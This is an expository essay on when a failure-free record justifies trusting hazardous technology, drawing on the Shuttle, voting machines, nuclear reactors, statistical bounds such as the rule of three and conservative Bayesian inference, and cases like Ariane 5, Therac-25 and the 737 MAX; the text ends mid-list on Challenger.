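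Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps and barely changed during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank. More debris then struck the vehicle, and the risk rose by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of foam punctured the wing of the Shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up during re-entry, killing another crew of seven. The changes that followed cut the risk by about 35%.

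The Shuttle became about seven and a half times safer, but even at the end a crew member was roughly 150,000 times more likely to die on a flight than an airline passenger is today, by Barnett's figures. NASA's *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* attributes much of the remaining risk to the basic design and the conditions of spaceflight, which NASA was unlikely to change before the programme ended.

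Some of the Shuttle's design problems came from the way NASA had built it. Aircraft engineers usually test materials and small parts before assembling them into larger ones. Feynman found that NASA had designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, engineers struggled to find the cause, and a simple repair could require redesigning the whole engine.

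Other rockets also became more reliable quickly at first, then more slowly. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to four launch programmes and found that the risk of loss initially halved about every 40 flights, as engineers found and fixed faults. After that, the risk fell more slowly. On their curve for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, the remaining risk took about 770 flights to halve. A falling failure rate can therefore level off far above what ordinary passengers would accept.

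The same NASA document also calls the Shuttle very reliable compared with other launch systems. The Shuttle may have deserved the trust of astronauts who understood the danger, but not that of a schoolteacher whom NASA had invited aboard a supposedly routine flight.

### Voting machines

A paperless voting machine stores votes only in its own memory. The voter touches a screen, the machine updates its totals, and officials read out the result when the polls close. American counties bought many of these machines after the 2000 presidential election, when officials in Florida struggled to interpret badly punched paper cards.

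A wrong total from a voting machine can look exactly like a right one. A bank customer who suspects an error can compare a receipt with a statement, but the secret ballot rules out any list of who voted for whom. The machines are also hard to improve, because a badly designed one could miscount for years without anyone noticing, whereas a bad boiler eventually burst in front of witnesses.

In 2006, voting machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice for Congress on about 18,000 ballots, in a race decided by 369 votes. A confusing screen layout may have led voters to overlook the contest, and government tests found no fault in the machines. But nobody could do an independent recount, because there was no paper record of the votes. The next year, Florida passed a law that returned most of its voters to paper ballots.

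Other governments withdrew voting machines without any sign of a miscount, because nobody could show that the machines were reliable. In 2006 Dutch campaigners showed on television that they could replace the software in the country's main voting machine within minutes, and the Netherlands went back to paper and pencil. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which the country's machines did not allow. Virginia withdrew its last paperless machines in 2017.

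In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a test for voting systems. A system is "software-independent" if a hidden fault in its software cannot change an election's outcome without leaving evidence that people can find. A paperless machine fails this test, but a system can pass if voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and officials keep the paper.

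Paper ballots help only if officials compare them with the scanner's results. Suppose a scanner misreads 2% of ballots, which could be enough to reverse a close race. If officials check 300 randomly chosen ballots against the scanner's record of each, the chance that none of them was misread is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If they find errors, they can count all the ballots by hand and correct the result. A closer race needs a larger sample, because a smaller error could change the winner.

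With this arrangement, people can use a scanner they do not trust. They still need to trust officials to guard the paper ballots and draw the sample fairly. If a machine fills in the ballot, they also need to trust the voter to read it. The method also requires a check that takes less work than doing the whole job by hand and happens before any harm is done. Election officials can recount ballots before anyone takes office, but checking a rocket after a failed launch cannot undo the failure.

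### Nuclear power

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first detailed attempt to calculate how often a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt, which may release radioactive material. It predicted one such core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

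Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the prediction had been right for every reactor, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, with about a 4% chance of three or more. The rate also depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five, or one in 3,000 reactor-years. And the study's prediction was for American reactors, which had only one of the three accidents.

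The world has only a few hundred power reactors, and they differ in design, age and regulation. Chernobyl's design was very different from those at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Engineers therefore have much less experience with any one reactor design than with a typical airliner, and we may learn little about any particular model by adding up all the reactors' years of operation.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the melting at Three Mile Island mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study had left out. Chernobyl began with operator errors of a kind that risk analyses did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the study may have been fairly accurate about the dangers it included, but people who live near a reactor are also exposed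 to those the analysts missed.

Benjamin and colleagues found a similar gap for the Shuttle. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. They therefore suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. For a familiar design developed without much time pressure, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk, but it can be up to nine times that risk for a radical design that a hierarchical organisation builds in a great hurry. If the calculated risk were 1 in 1,000 and the margin four times that, the total would be 5 in 1,000, or 1 in 200. These multipliers are rough, since most of the data come from rockets.

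Defenders of nuclear power reply that its safety should be judged by deaths rather than core melts. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. Estimates that include Chernobyl and Fukushima put nuclear power's deaths per unit of electricity hundreds of times lower than coal's, mainly because coal smoke kills people every year even when the power station works properly. Critics answer that a single accident can do other harm, forcing whole towns to move and leaving land unusable for decades. They also dispute how many people will eventually die because of Chernobyl.

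The defenders of nuclear power have the better argument if the choice is between nuclear power and coal and the aim is to save lives. But their reply does not show that engineers could predict how often reactors would melt down, and people were supposed to accept reactors partly because of such predictions.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Three Mile Island also prompted the best-known argument that some technologies will always have serious accidents. A valve in the cooling system stuck open, but a light on the control panel made the operators think it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. Each fault was small, and the operators' responses made sense to them at the time.

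Charles Perrow, whose "normal accidents" came up in connection with airliners, published his theory in 1984. He considered the whole system, which, as *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* explains, includes procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as well as the design and equipment. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly work out.
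2. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to stop it.
3. Small faults always occur. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some of them will eventually combine into a serious accident.
4. Extra safety devices make the system more complex, which creates new ways for faults to combine.
5. Therefore no amount of effort can prevent all such accidents.

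Even if the argument is right, we can't tell from it how often the accidents will happen. A system with a fixed chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail if people run it for long enough, whether that chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Most people would use the safer system and refuse the other. The argument therefore matters most for technologies where a single accident would be intolerable.

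Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the theory also predicts accidents poorly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. He put mining and manufacturing in less dangerous categories, although mines, oil refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have used accident rates to judge how complex and tightly coupled some systems were. If he did, those rates cannot confirm his theory.

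Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity makes a system harder to analyse and that backups have limits. They object to treating complexity and coupling as fixed features of an industry, because designers can often change them. The designers of air traffic control, for example, divided the sky into sectors with few connections between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that someone usually has time to correct a mistake. Loosening a system like this often makes it less efficient, so its owners may prefer not to.

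Another group of researchers argued that good organisations can run hazardous systems safely. In work from 1991 that Leveson and colleagues discuss, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other operations with long safety records. They and like-minded researchers found that such organisations had expert staff and stable technical processes, gave safety a high priority, paid attention to small problems, and let front-line workers depart from a foolish rule in an emergency.

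The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this research seriously and urged NASA to copy some of the same features. It wanted an independent safety organisation, and it wanted the people with authority over technical requirements to be separate from those who managed schedules and costs. It also warned that the energy that follows an accident fades, and that even a reformed NASA could not eliminate the risk of spaceflight.

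The research on reliable organisations does not refute Perrow. Leveson and colleagues argue that the systems it covered were less tightly coupled than they looked. Aircraft carriers, for example, could delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited. The researchers also chose these organisations for their good records. Showing that the organisations' habits prevented accidents would also require looking for others that had accidents despite having the same habits.

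Near misses do not settle the dispute either. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many alarming incidents with nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues observe that some readers may see these as proof of luck and others as proof that the safeguards worked.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than either side makes. Good organisations can make a complex system much safer, especially if they can also make its parts less dependent on one another, but they may not be able to make it safe enough.

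### How to compare technologies fairly

People who defend a new technology by pointing to aircraft start with a success, as the researchers who studied aircraft carriers did. Boilers, lifts and airliners come to mind because people still use them, while people have mostly forgotten the projects that failed early. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

If 100 dangerous technologies had entered early use, someone could name three that later became safe whether 5% or 95% of them did. The three examples would prove that a dangerous technology can become safe, but they would be almost no help in estimating how likely that is.

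The same objection applies to a list of failures. The Shuttle and the paperless voting machine show that some dangerous or doubtful technologies never earn trust, but not that this is true of most of them.

A fair comparison would choose its cases by how they began. It might include every technology that the public was asked to rely on before anyone had shown it was safe. That list would contain passenger aeroplanes, but also passenger airships, which had no future after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. A wider list would add projects that were promised but never entered service, such as the National Aerospace Plane and the X-33. According to the Columbia Board, these two proposed successors to the Shuttle depended on leaps in technology that engineers could not achieve.

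The cases should also involve similar harms. Leveson and colleagues say it makes no sense to compare the likelihood of accidents in a bakery and a chemical plant without considering what the accidents would do. A technology whose failures destroy towns can't improve by trial and error in the same way as one whose failures spoil bread.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares rockets with aeroplanes. In their early days, both crashed about as often as they flew. By 2003 aeroplanes seldom crashed, but rockets still failed on 2–5% of launches. The Board suggests two reasons for the difference. Manufacturers built more than a million aircraft in aviation's first fifty years, and most of them flew many times. In almost fifty years of spaceflight, people had launched only about 4,500 rockets towards orbit, and nearly all were used once. Aircraft designers could also raise speeds a little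 at a time, while a rocket has to reach about 17,500 miles per hour on its first trip to orbit.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has since flown hundreds of times and failed on fewer than 1% of its launches, which fits Downer's account of how airliners improved. A technology that looks like a failure after fifty years may just need more use, so a fair list of failures would also record how much each technology had been used and how long its users had waited.

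Whoever compiles the list should define success before looking at the results. The Shuttle's risk fell by a large amount, but it was still too dangerous for a schoolteacher to reasonably board as a passenger, so it could count as a success or a failure depending on the test.

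## How much failure-free use does it take to justify trust?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in N tasks, people need to see it complete about 3N tasks without a failure. A company can collect that much evidence about a program that pays invoices, but nobody can collect it about an airliner's computers before the plane carries passengers. Confidence in such systems therefore has to come partly from evidence that exists before the test begins.

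### The rule of three

Suppose that a program pays a company's invoices, and that a severe failure means sending money to the wrong account. The company will accept at most one severe failure in 10,000 invoices. If the program fails on each invoice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it pays n invoices without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 in 10,000, the program has a 90% chance of paying 1,000 invoices correctly and a 37% chance of paying 10,000. A clean record of either length is weak evidence, because a program with a barely acceptable failure rate could easily have produced it. The company needs a value of n at which that chance falls to 5%:

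(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the invoice program, 3/p is 30,000 invoices. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6.

The best-known use of this rule concerns driverless cars. In the United States, about one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, converts this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

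"95% confidence" means that a car no safer than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. People often take it to mean a 95% chance that the car is safe enough. To work out that chance, we also need to know how likely the car was to be safe enough before the test.

A car can also fail the test despite being safer than the average human driver. A car as safe as the average driver would have a 95% chance of killing someone before finishing the test. To have a 90% chance of finishing without killing anyone, it would need to be about 28 times safer.

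### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The American aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show that an aircraft meets this limit. That is about 340,000 years of operation, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

The limit is not too strict, because even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

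Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that the program runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen a program run for some time without failure can give it only even odds of running that long again, so even odds of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing. The researchers then asked whether other kinds of evidence could make up for the lack of testing.

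Developers can fix each fault as it appears, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In the test data for one command-and-control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

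A developer's good history helps only a little more. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nobody had an opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure the resemblance.

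Several teams can write the same program separately, so that if one version fails, another may still work. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would justify somewhat more confidence, but would still fall far short of establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

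Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, summarise these papers as arguing that nobody could convincingly show that the software had no faults, or feasibly test it enough to show that the remaining faults would cause catastrophes rarely enough.

This conclusion concerns what people can know before a system enters service, so it doesn't rule out software that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good engineers might achieve one failure in a billion hours, but thought nobody would know until the system had been in use for a very long time.

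Regulators and industry have dealt with the problem in two ways. Western aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence that they followed strict development and checking practices, not for proof of the software's failure rate. The British nuclear industry arranged its plants so that they would not depend on extremely reliable software.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* describes the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in England in the early 1990s. The software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The plant also had a simpler shutdown system that used no software, and a review found that, with this backup, the software could be allowed to fail once in 1,000 emergencies. The regulators accepted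 this less demanding target, and extensive tests later supported it. Showing with 99% confidence that the software meets this target takes 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure, compared with about 46,000 for the original target.

### How earlier evidence helps

A clean record justifies more trust when people already had good reason to think the system was safe. Suppose the invoice program includes a short, simple checker that blocks any payment to an account outside an approved list. Independent experts have examined every line of the checker. They think there is a 90% chance that the whole program has no dangerous fault, meaning one that could send money to the wrong account. The program then pays 10,000 invoices without a severe failure. The company wants to know how likely the program is to pay the next 50,000 correctly.

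Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out a cautious answer, which takes five steps:

1. Let P be the chance, before the program enters use, that it has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never have a severe failure.
2. Let x be the chance that a faulty program would have got through the past use without failing. The chance that the program gets through, faulty or not, is P + (1 − P)x.
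3. Let r be the amount of future use divided by the amount of past use. A faulty program gets through both with probability x^(1+r), because each further stretch of the same length multiplies its chance by x.
4. The chance that the program gets through both, faulty or not, is therefore P + (1 − P)x^(1+r). Since it has already got through the past use, its chance of getting through the future use is

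[P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

5. Nobody knows x, so the company should use the value that makes this result lowest.

In the example, P is 0.9 and r is 5. The answer depends on x as follows:

| Chance that a faulty program would have paid the first 10,000 invoices correctly (x) | Chance that the program pays the next 50,000 correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 94.9% |
| 69% | 94.0% |
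| 90% | 96.3% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

The lowest result, 94%, occurs when x is 69%. A faulty program would then fail about once in 27,000 invoices, rarely enough to get through the first 10,000 but often enough that it would probably fail in the next 50,000. If x is small, a faulty program would probably have failed already, so the clean record is good evidence that there is no fault. If x is close to 100%, the fault causes failures so rarely that it probably won't cause one in the next 50,000 invoices either.

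Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the 94% minimum holds whatever the experts believe about the failure rate of a faulty program, even if they have no idea which rates are likely. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. It is Bayesian because it revises a probability in the light of new evidence, and conservative because it assumes the worst about anything the experts have not specified.

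### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues (2022) start from the risk people will accept and calculate how much further use stays within it, an amount they call the confidence horizon. With a 90% prior chance of no dangerous fault and an accepted risk of about 6%, the horizon is five times the past use. Keeping the same horizon with an accepted risk of 5% would require a prior of about 92%.

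If a mine runs a fixed number of driverless trucks for a year without a mishap, the horizon is another five years. If the number of trucks grows, the fleet will use up the same amount of driving sooner. Suppose that a factory adds trucks at a steady rate, starting from none. The number of trucks is then proportional to the time since production began, and their total driving is proportional to the square of that time. With a horizon of five times past use, total driving may reach six times its present amount. If T is the time elapsed so far and H is the horizon in calendar time, then

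(T + H)² = 6T², so H = (√6 − 1)T ≈ 1.45T.

After one year of steady growth, the horizon is therefore about a year and five months instead of five years. This is true for any constant production rate.

Speeding up production shortens the horizon further in calendar time. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for those five vehicles. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the horizon in about ten months. If the factory instead adds only three a month for the first year and then ten a month, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

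A company can use this to plan a staged deployment, starting with a few machines and adding more as the record grows. Before each expansion, it can calculate how long the existing evidence will cover the larger fleet. If that period is too short for people to learn from the new machines and react, the company can expand more slowly.

Bishop and colleagues also apply the method to test cars on public roads. They suppose a developer is 80% confident that its car will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap at each stage. The horizon is then three times past use. One car drives for a month, three cars for the next month, and nine for the month after that. This adds up to 13 car-months, so the horizon is 39 car-months, enough for the nine cars to drive for another 4.3 months.

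Over the first 100 car-months of this plan, the total risk of a mishap is at most about 21%. That is the 20% chance that the developer was wrong about the car, plus a little under 1% for the risk of a mishap if the developer was right. Expanding slowly makes the first mishap more likely to happen while few cars are on the road, so the developer can stop before many more people are hurt, although it does not make a bad car safer.

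The early risk comes mostly from the chance that the developer's safety claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates this with imaginary airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% turn out to have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of

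0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Making the good models ten times safer would barely change this number. It would help much more to have separate evidence that even a bad model cannot be very dangerous. If the bad models had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Accident-free use gradually reduces doubt about a system's safety. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a regulator who is 80% sure that a system's risk is at most 1 in 100,000 per use. On their worst-case calculation, the regulator needs to see about 1,000 uses without an accident before treating the risk as 1 in 10,000. They recommend that regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, because the result depends heavily on both.

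### How much does the record add?

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that confidence in a system over much more use than it has already had must rest mostly on prior beliefs. We can test this by putting different priors into the formula. The table shows the lowest possible probability that a system with no failures so far will complete various amounts of further use without failing.

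| Prior chance of no dangerous fault | As much use again | 5 times as much | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

With a 50% prior, a failure-free record raises the chance of getting through the same amount of use again without failure to at least 83%. For 100 times as much use, that figure is almost the same as the prior, so the company would learn very little about the next million invoices from the first 10,000.

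A weak prior can be enough to justify trust for a short period. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a prior of about 7% gives 95% confidence that the technology will run without failure for a further period 4% as long as its past use. For 95% confidence over a period 100 times as long as its past use, the prior must be about 95%.

One might suspect that the prior matters so much only because the method assumes the worst about faulty systems. But other assumptions make it matter even more. Suppose that the invoice program has paid 10,000 invoices correctly, and the company wants to know about the next 50,000:

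- An observer who starts from ignorance, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, gets 1/6, or 17%.
- An observer with a 90% prior who assumes the worst about faulty programs gets 94%.
- An observer with the same prior who thinks that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100% gets more than 99.99%.

All three have seen the same record. The last observer's assumption implies that a faulty program fails on half of all invoices on average. Such a program would almost certainly have failed within the first 10,000, so after a clean record this observer is almost certain that there is no fault. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this choice of prior can seem cautious while producing very optimistic predictions.

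The claim about long horizons is therefore right, and people who rely on a long horizon should check where the prior came from. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that it may come from a developer's record of similar products that all proved to be free of faults, or from knowledge that the developer's checks catch a high share of faults. By the formula for successful projects given earlier, 8 successes in a row would justify a 90% prior, but a 99% prior would take 98. Even these figures assume that the earlier products had no faults, when we know only that nobody has found any.

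Safety standards specify development practices, but they don't establish how much confidence those practices justify. One theory is that following the standards justifies confidence that software has no faults, and that this confidence supports cautious predictions of failure-free use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to test this theory.

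A simple checker, or a device that stops a mine truck when something is in its way, could plausibly have a substantial chance of containing no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues do not expect this of a self-driving car on public roads, so they replace "no dangerous fault" with "a failure rate below some very low limit". This gives nearly the same answers over short periods, but over long periods the risk from even a very low failure rate adds up.

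Strong prior evidence can still greatly reduce the testing needed. If engineers were already 90% confident that a driverless car was 100 times safer than the average human driver, 69 million miles without a death would make them 95% confident that it was at least as safe as the average. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Strigini notes that if the engineers were only 10% confident beforehand, the cautious method would require more miles than Kalra and Paddock's.

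### What could make the record worthless?

All these calculations depend on four assumptions:

- The system in future use is the same as the system that built the record.
- The operating conditions and the mix of tasks stay the same.
- Each trial has the same chance of failure, and one trial's result does not affect another's.
- Somebody notices every failure.

Small departures from these assumptions can matter a lot. If the company notices only half of the wrong payments, it needs 60,000 apparently correct invoices instead of 30,000. If a fault affects every invoice from certain suppliers, 30,000 invoices from ten suppliers are much weaker evidence than 30,000 that each come from a different supplier. Driving a car only in summer doesn't test how it handles ice. A small fleet is especially likely to give an unrepresentative record, because a few test cars can't visit all the places where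 later cars will drive.

A failure affects the two methods differently. Under the rule of three, the tester can allow for one failure by running about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. The invoice program would then need to process about 47,000 invoices with no more than one severe failure. This works only if the tester chose the rule in advance and nobody changes the program during the test.

The method based on a prior chance of no dangerous fault is much more sensitive to failures. One failure caused by the design proves that there was a fault, so the argument for the horizon no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is the correct response for a product that people believed to be almost free of faults. Its owners would normally take it out of service and repair it, or show that the failure had some other cause.

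The timing of the failure matters when the original claim was only that failures would be very rare. Suppose the claim is that a car will average at most one serious accident per 100 million kilometres. If the car meets that target, the chance of an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is no more than 0.1%, so an accident that early is strong evidence against the claim. After 70 million kilometres, a car that only just meets the target has about a 50% chance of having had an accident, so a single accident is only weak evidence against the claim. Once there have been many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate.

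Repairing the fault creates another difficulty, because the record belongs to the system as it was before the repair. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts evidence from past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think a critic could reasonably call this too strict. A small change rarely makes a system much worse, so the old record should still count as some evidence. They propose that engineers state how confident they are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, based on how often similar changes have made systems less safe.

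Suppose the company is 95% sure that an update has not made the invoice program more likely to fail. The old version had at most a 6% chance of a severe failure in the next 50,000 invoices. Adding the 5% doubt about the update gives at most 11%, so the new version has at least an 89% chance of paying them all correctly, down from at least 94%. But after ten such updates with no new evidence, the doubts could add up to 50%, and the original record would give the company very little reason to trust the program.

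This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that any update that makes the program worse will cause a failure. Salako and colleagues use more refined methods and find that similar-sounding claims of improvement can justify quite different amounts of confidence, and that evidence of improvement sometimes adds none.

Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about updates, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They also cite evidence that some large programs, after many repairs, reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. They write that developers could, in principle, build up a record of very high reliability by making small changes and leaving each version in use long enough to show that it is reliable. But this works only if a change to one part has simple and predictable effects on the rest, and in complex software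 it often doesn't.

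## When does a good record mislead?

A good record misleads when it comes from a different system, when someone has counted warnings as successes, or when the people watching for failures have stopped paying attention. Engineers and managers have made all of these mistakes with well-known machines, and most of the successes they cited were real.

### Records from a different system

The Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software ran in the unit that sent the main computer data on which way the rocket was pointing. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that one routine served only to align this unit before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without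 a 45-minute realignment. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this, but the engineers kept the routine, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the routine could store, so the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any error. The designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit could cover. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

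The engineers knew that seven numbers in the software could overflow in this way. They protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They had also agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault, and that it was risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. Downer attributes much of the safety of airliners to stable designs, but a stable design's record remains good evidence only if the conditions also stay the same.

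The Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Parts of its software came from the older Therac-6, and it shared some routines with another older machine, the Therac-20. Both older machines also had hardware interlocks that stopped them from operating in a dangerous state. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that the manufacturer, AECL, did not duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

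The Therac-20 contained one of the software errors behind the fatal overdoses on the newer Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries. Its good record was therefore partly due to the interlocks. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until it had killed patients on the Therac-25.

AECL had little other evidence that the software was safe. It left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, claiming that extensive testing had reduced them. In the same analysis, AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Its quality manager later told users that the testing amounted to 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less often than about once in 900 hours.

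Hospitals did not get an accurate record either. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. In March it gave similar assurances to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, after an overdose there. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

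Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push down the noses of two MAX aircraft repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that its successful performance there was sufficient evidence for the MAX. But the two versions differed in ways that mattered, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes:

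| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supplying MCAS | at least two | one at a time |
| Movements of the tail stabiliser per activation | one | repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | limited | up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement |
| How pilots could stop it | pull back on the stick | carry out an emergency procedure |

The tanker's record was also short. The US Air Force received its first KC-46 in January 2019, almost two years after the FAA certified the MAX. In *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the power of MCAS as safety issues.

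According to the House committee, Boeing also made MCAS seem familiar by presenting it to the FAA as a modification of an older system, Speed Trim. According to a 2013 internal email, emphasising its novelty might mean "greater certification and training impact". At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it work at low speed, but an international review found that some certification documents still described the earlier version.

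American aviation's safety record added to the false confidence. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had only one passenger death. The acting head of the FAA was still quoting this record in May 2019, after both crashes. It was still accurate, because neither airline was American. But it was weak evidence about a new system on a new aircraft, especially as the FAA had by then delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification tasks to Boeing. The committee concluded that the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

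### Warnings that people counted as successes

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage in the same type of joint on seven earlier flights. The boosters were built in sections, and each joint between sections had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas inside. The gas was not supposed to burn the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. All seven flights with damage landed safely, and each landing made the damage seem less alarming.

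The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that engineers and managers had repeatedly gone through the same steps:

1. After a flight, engineers find something that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally report it as an added risk.
3. They study it, run tests and find an explanation.
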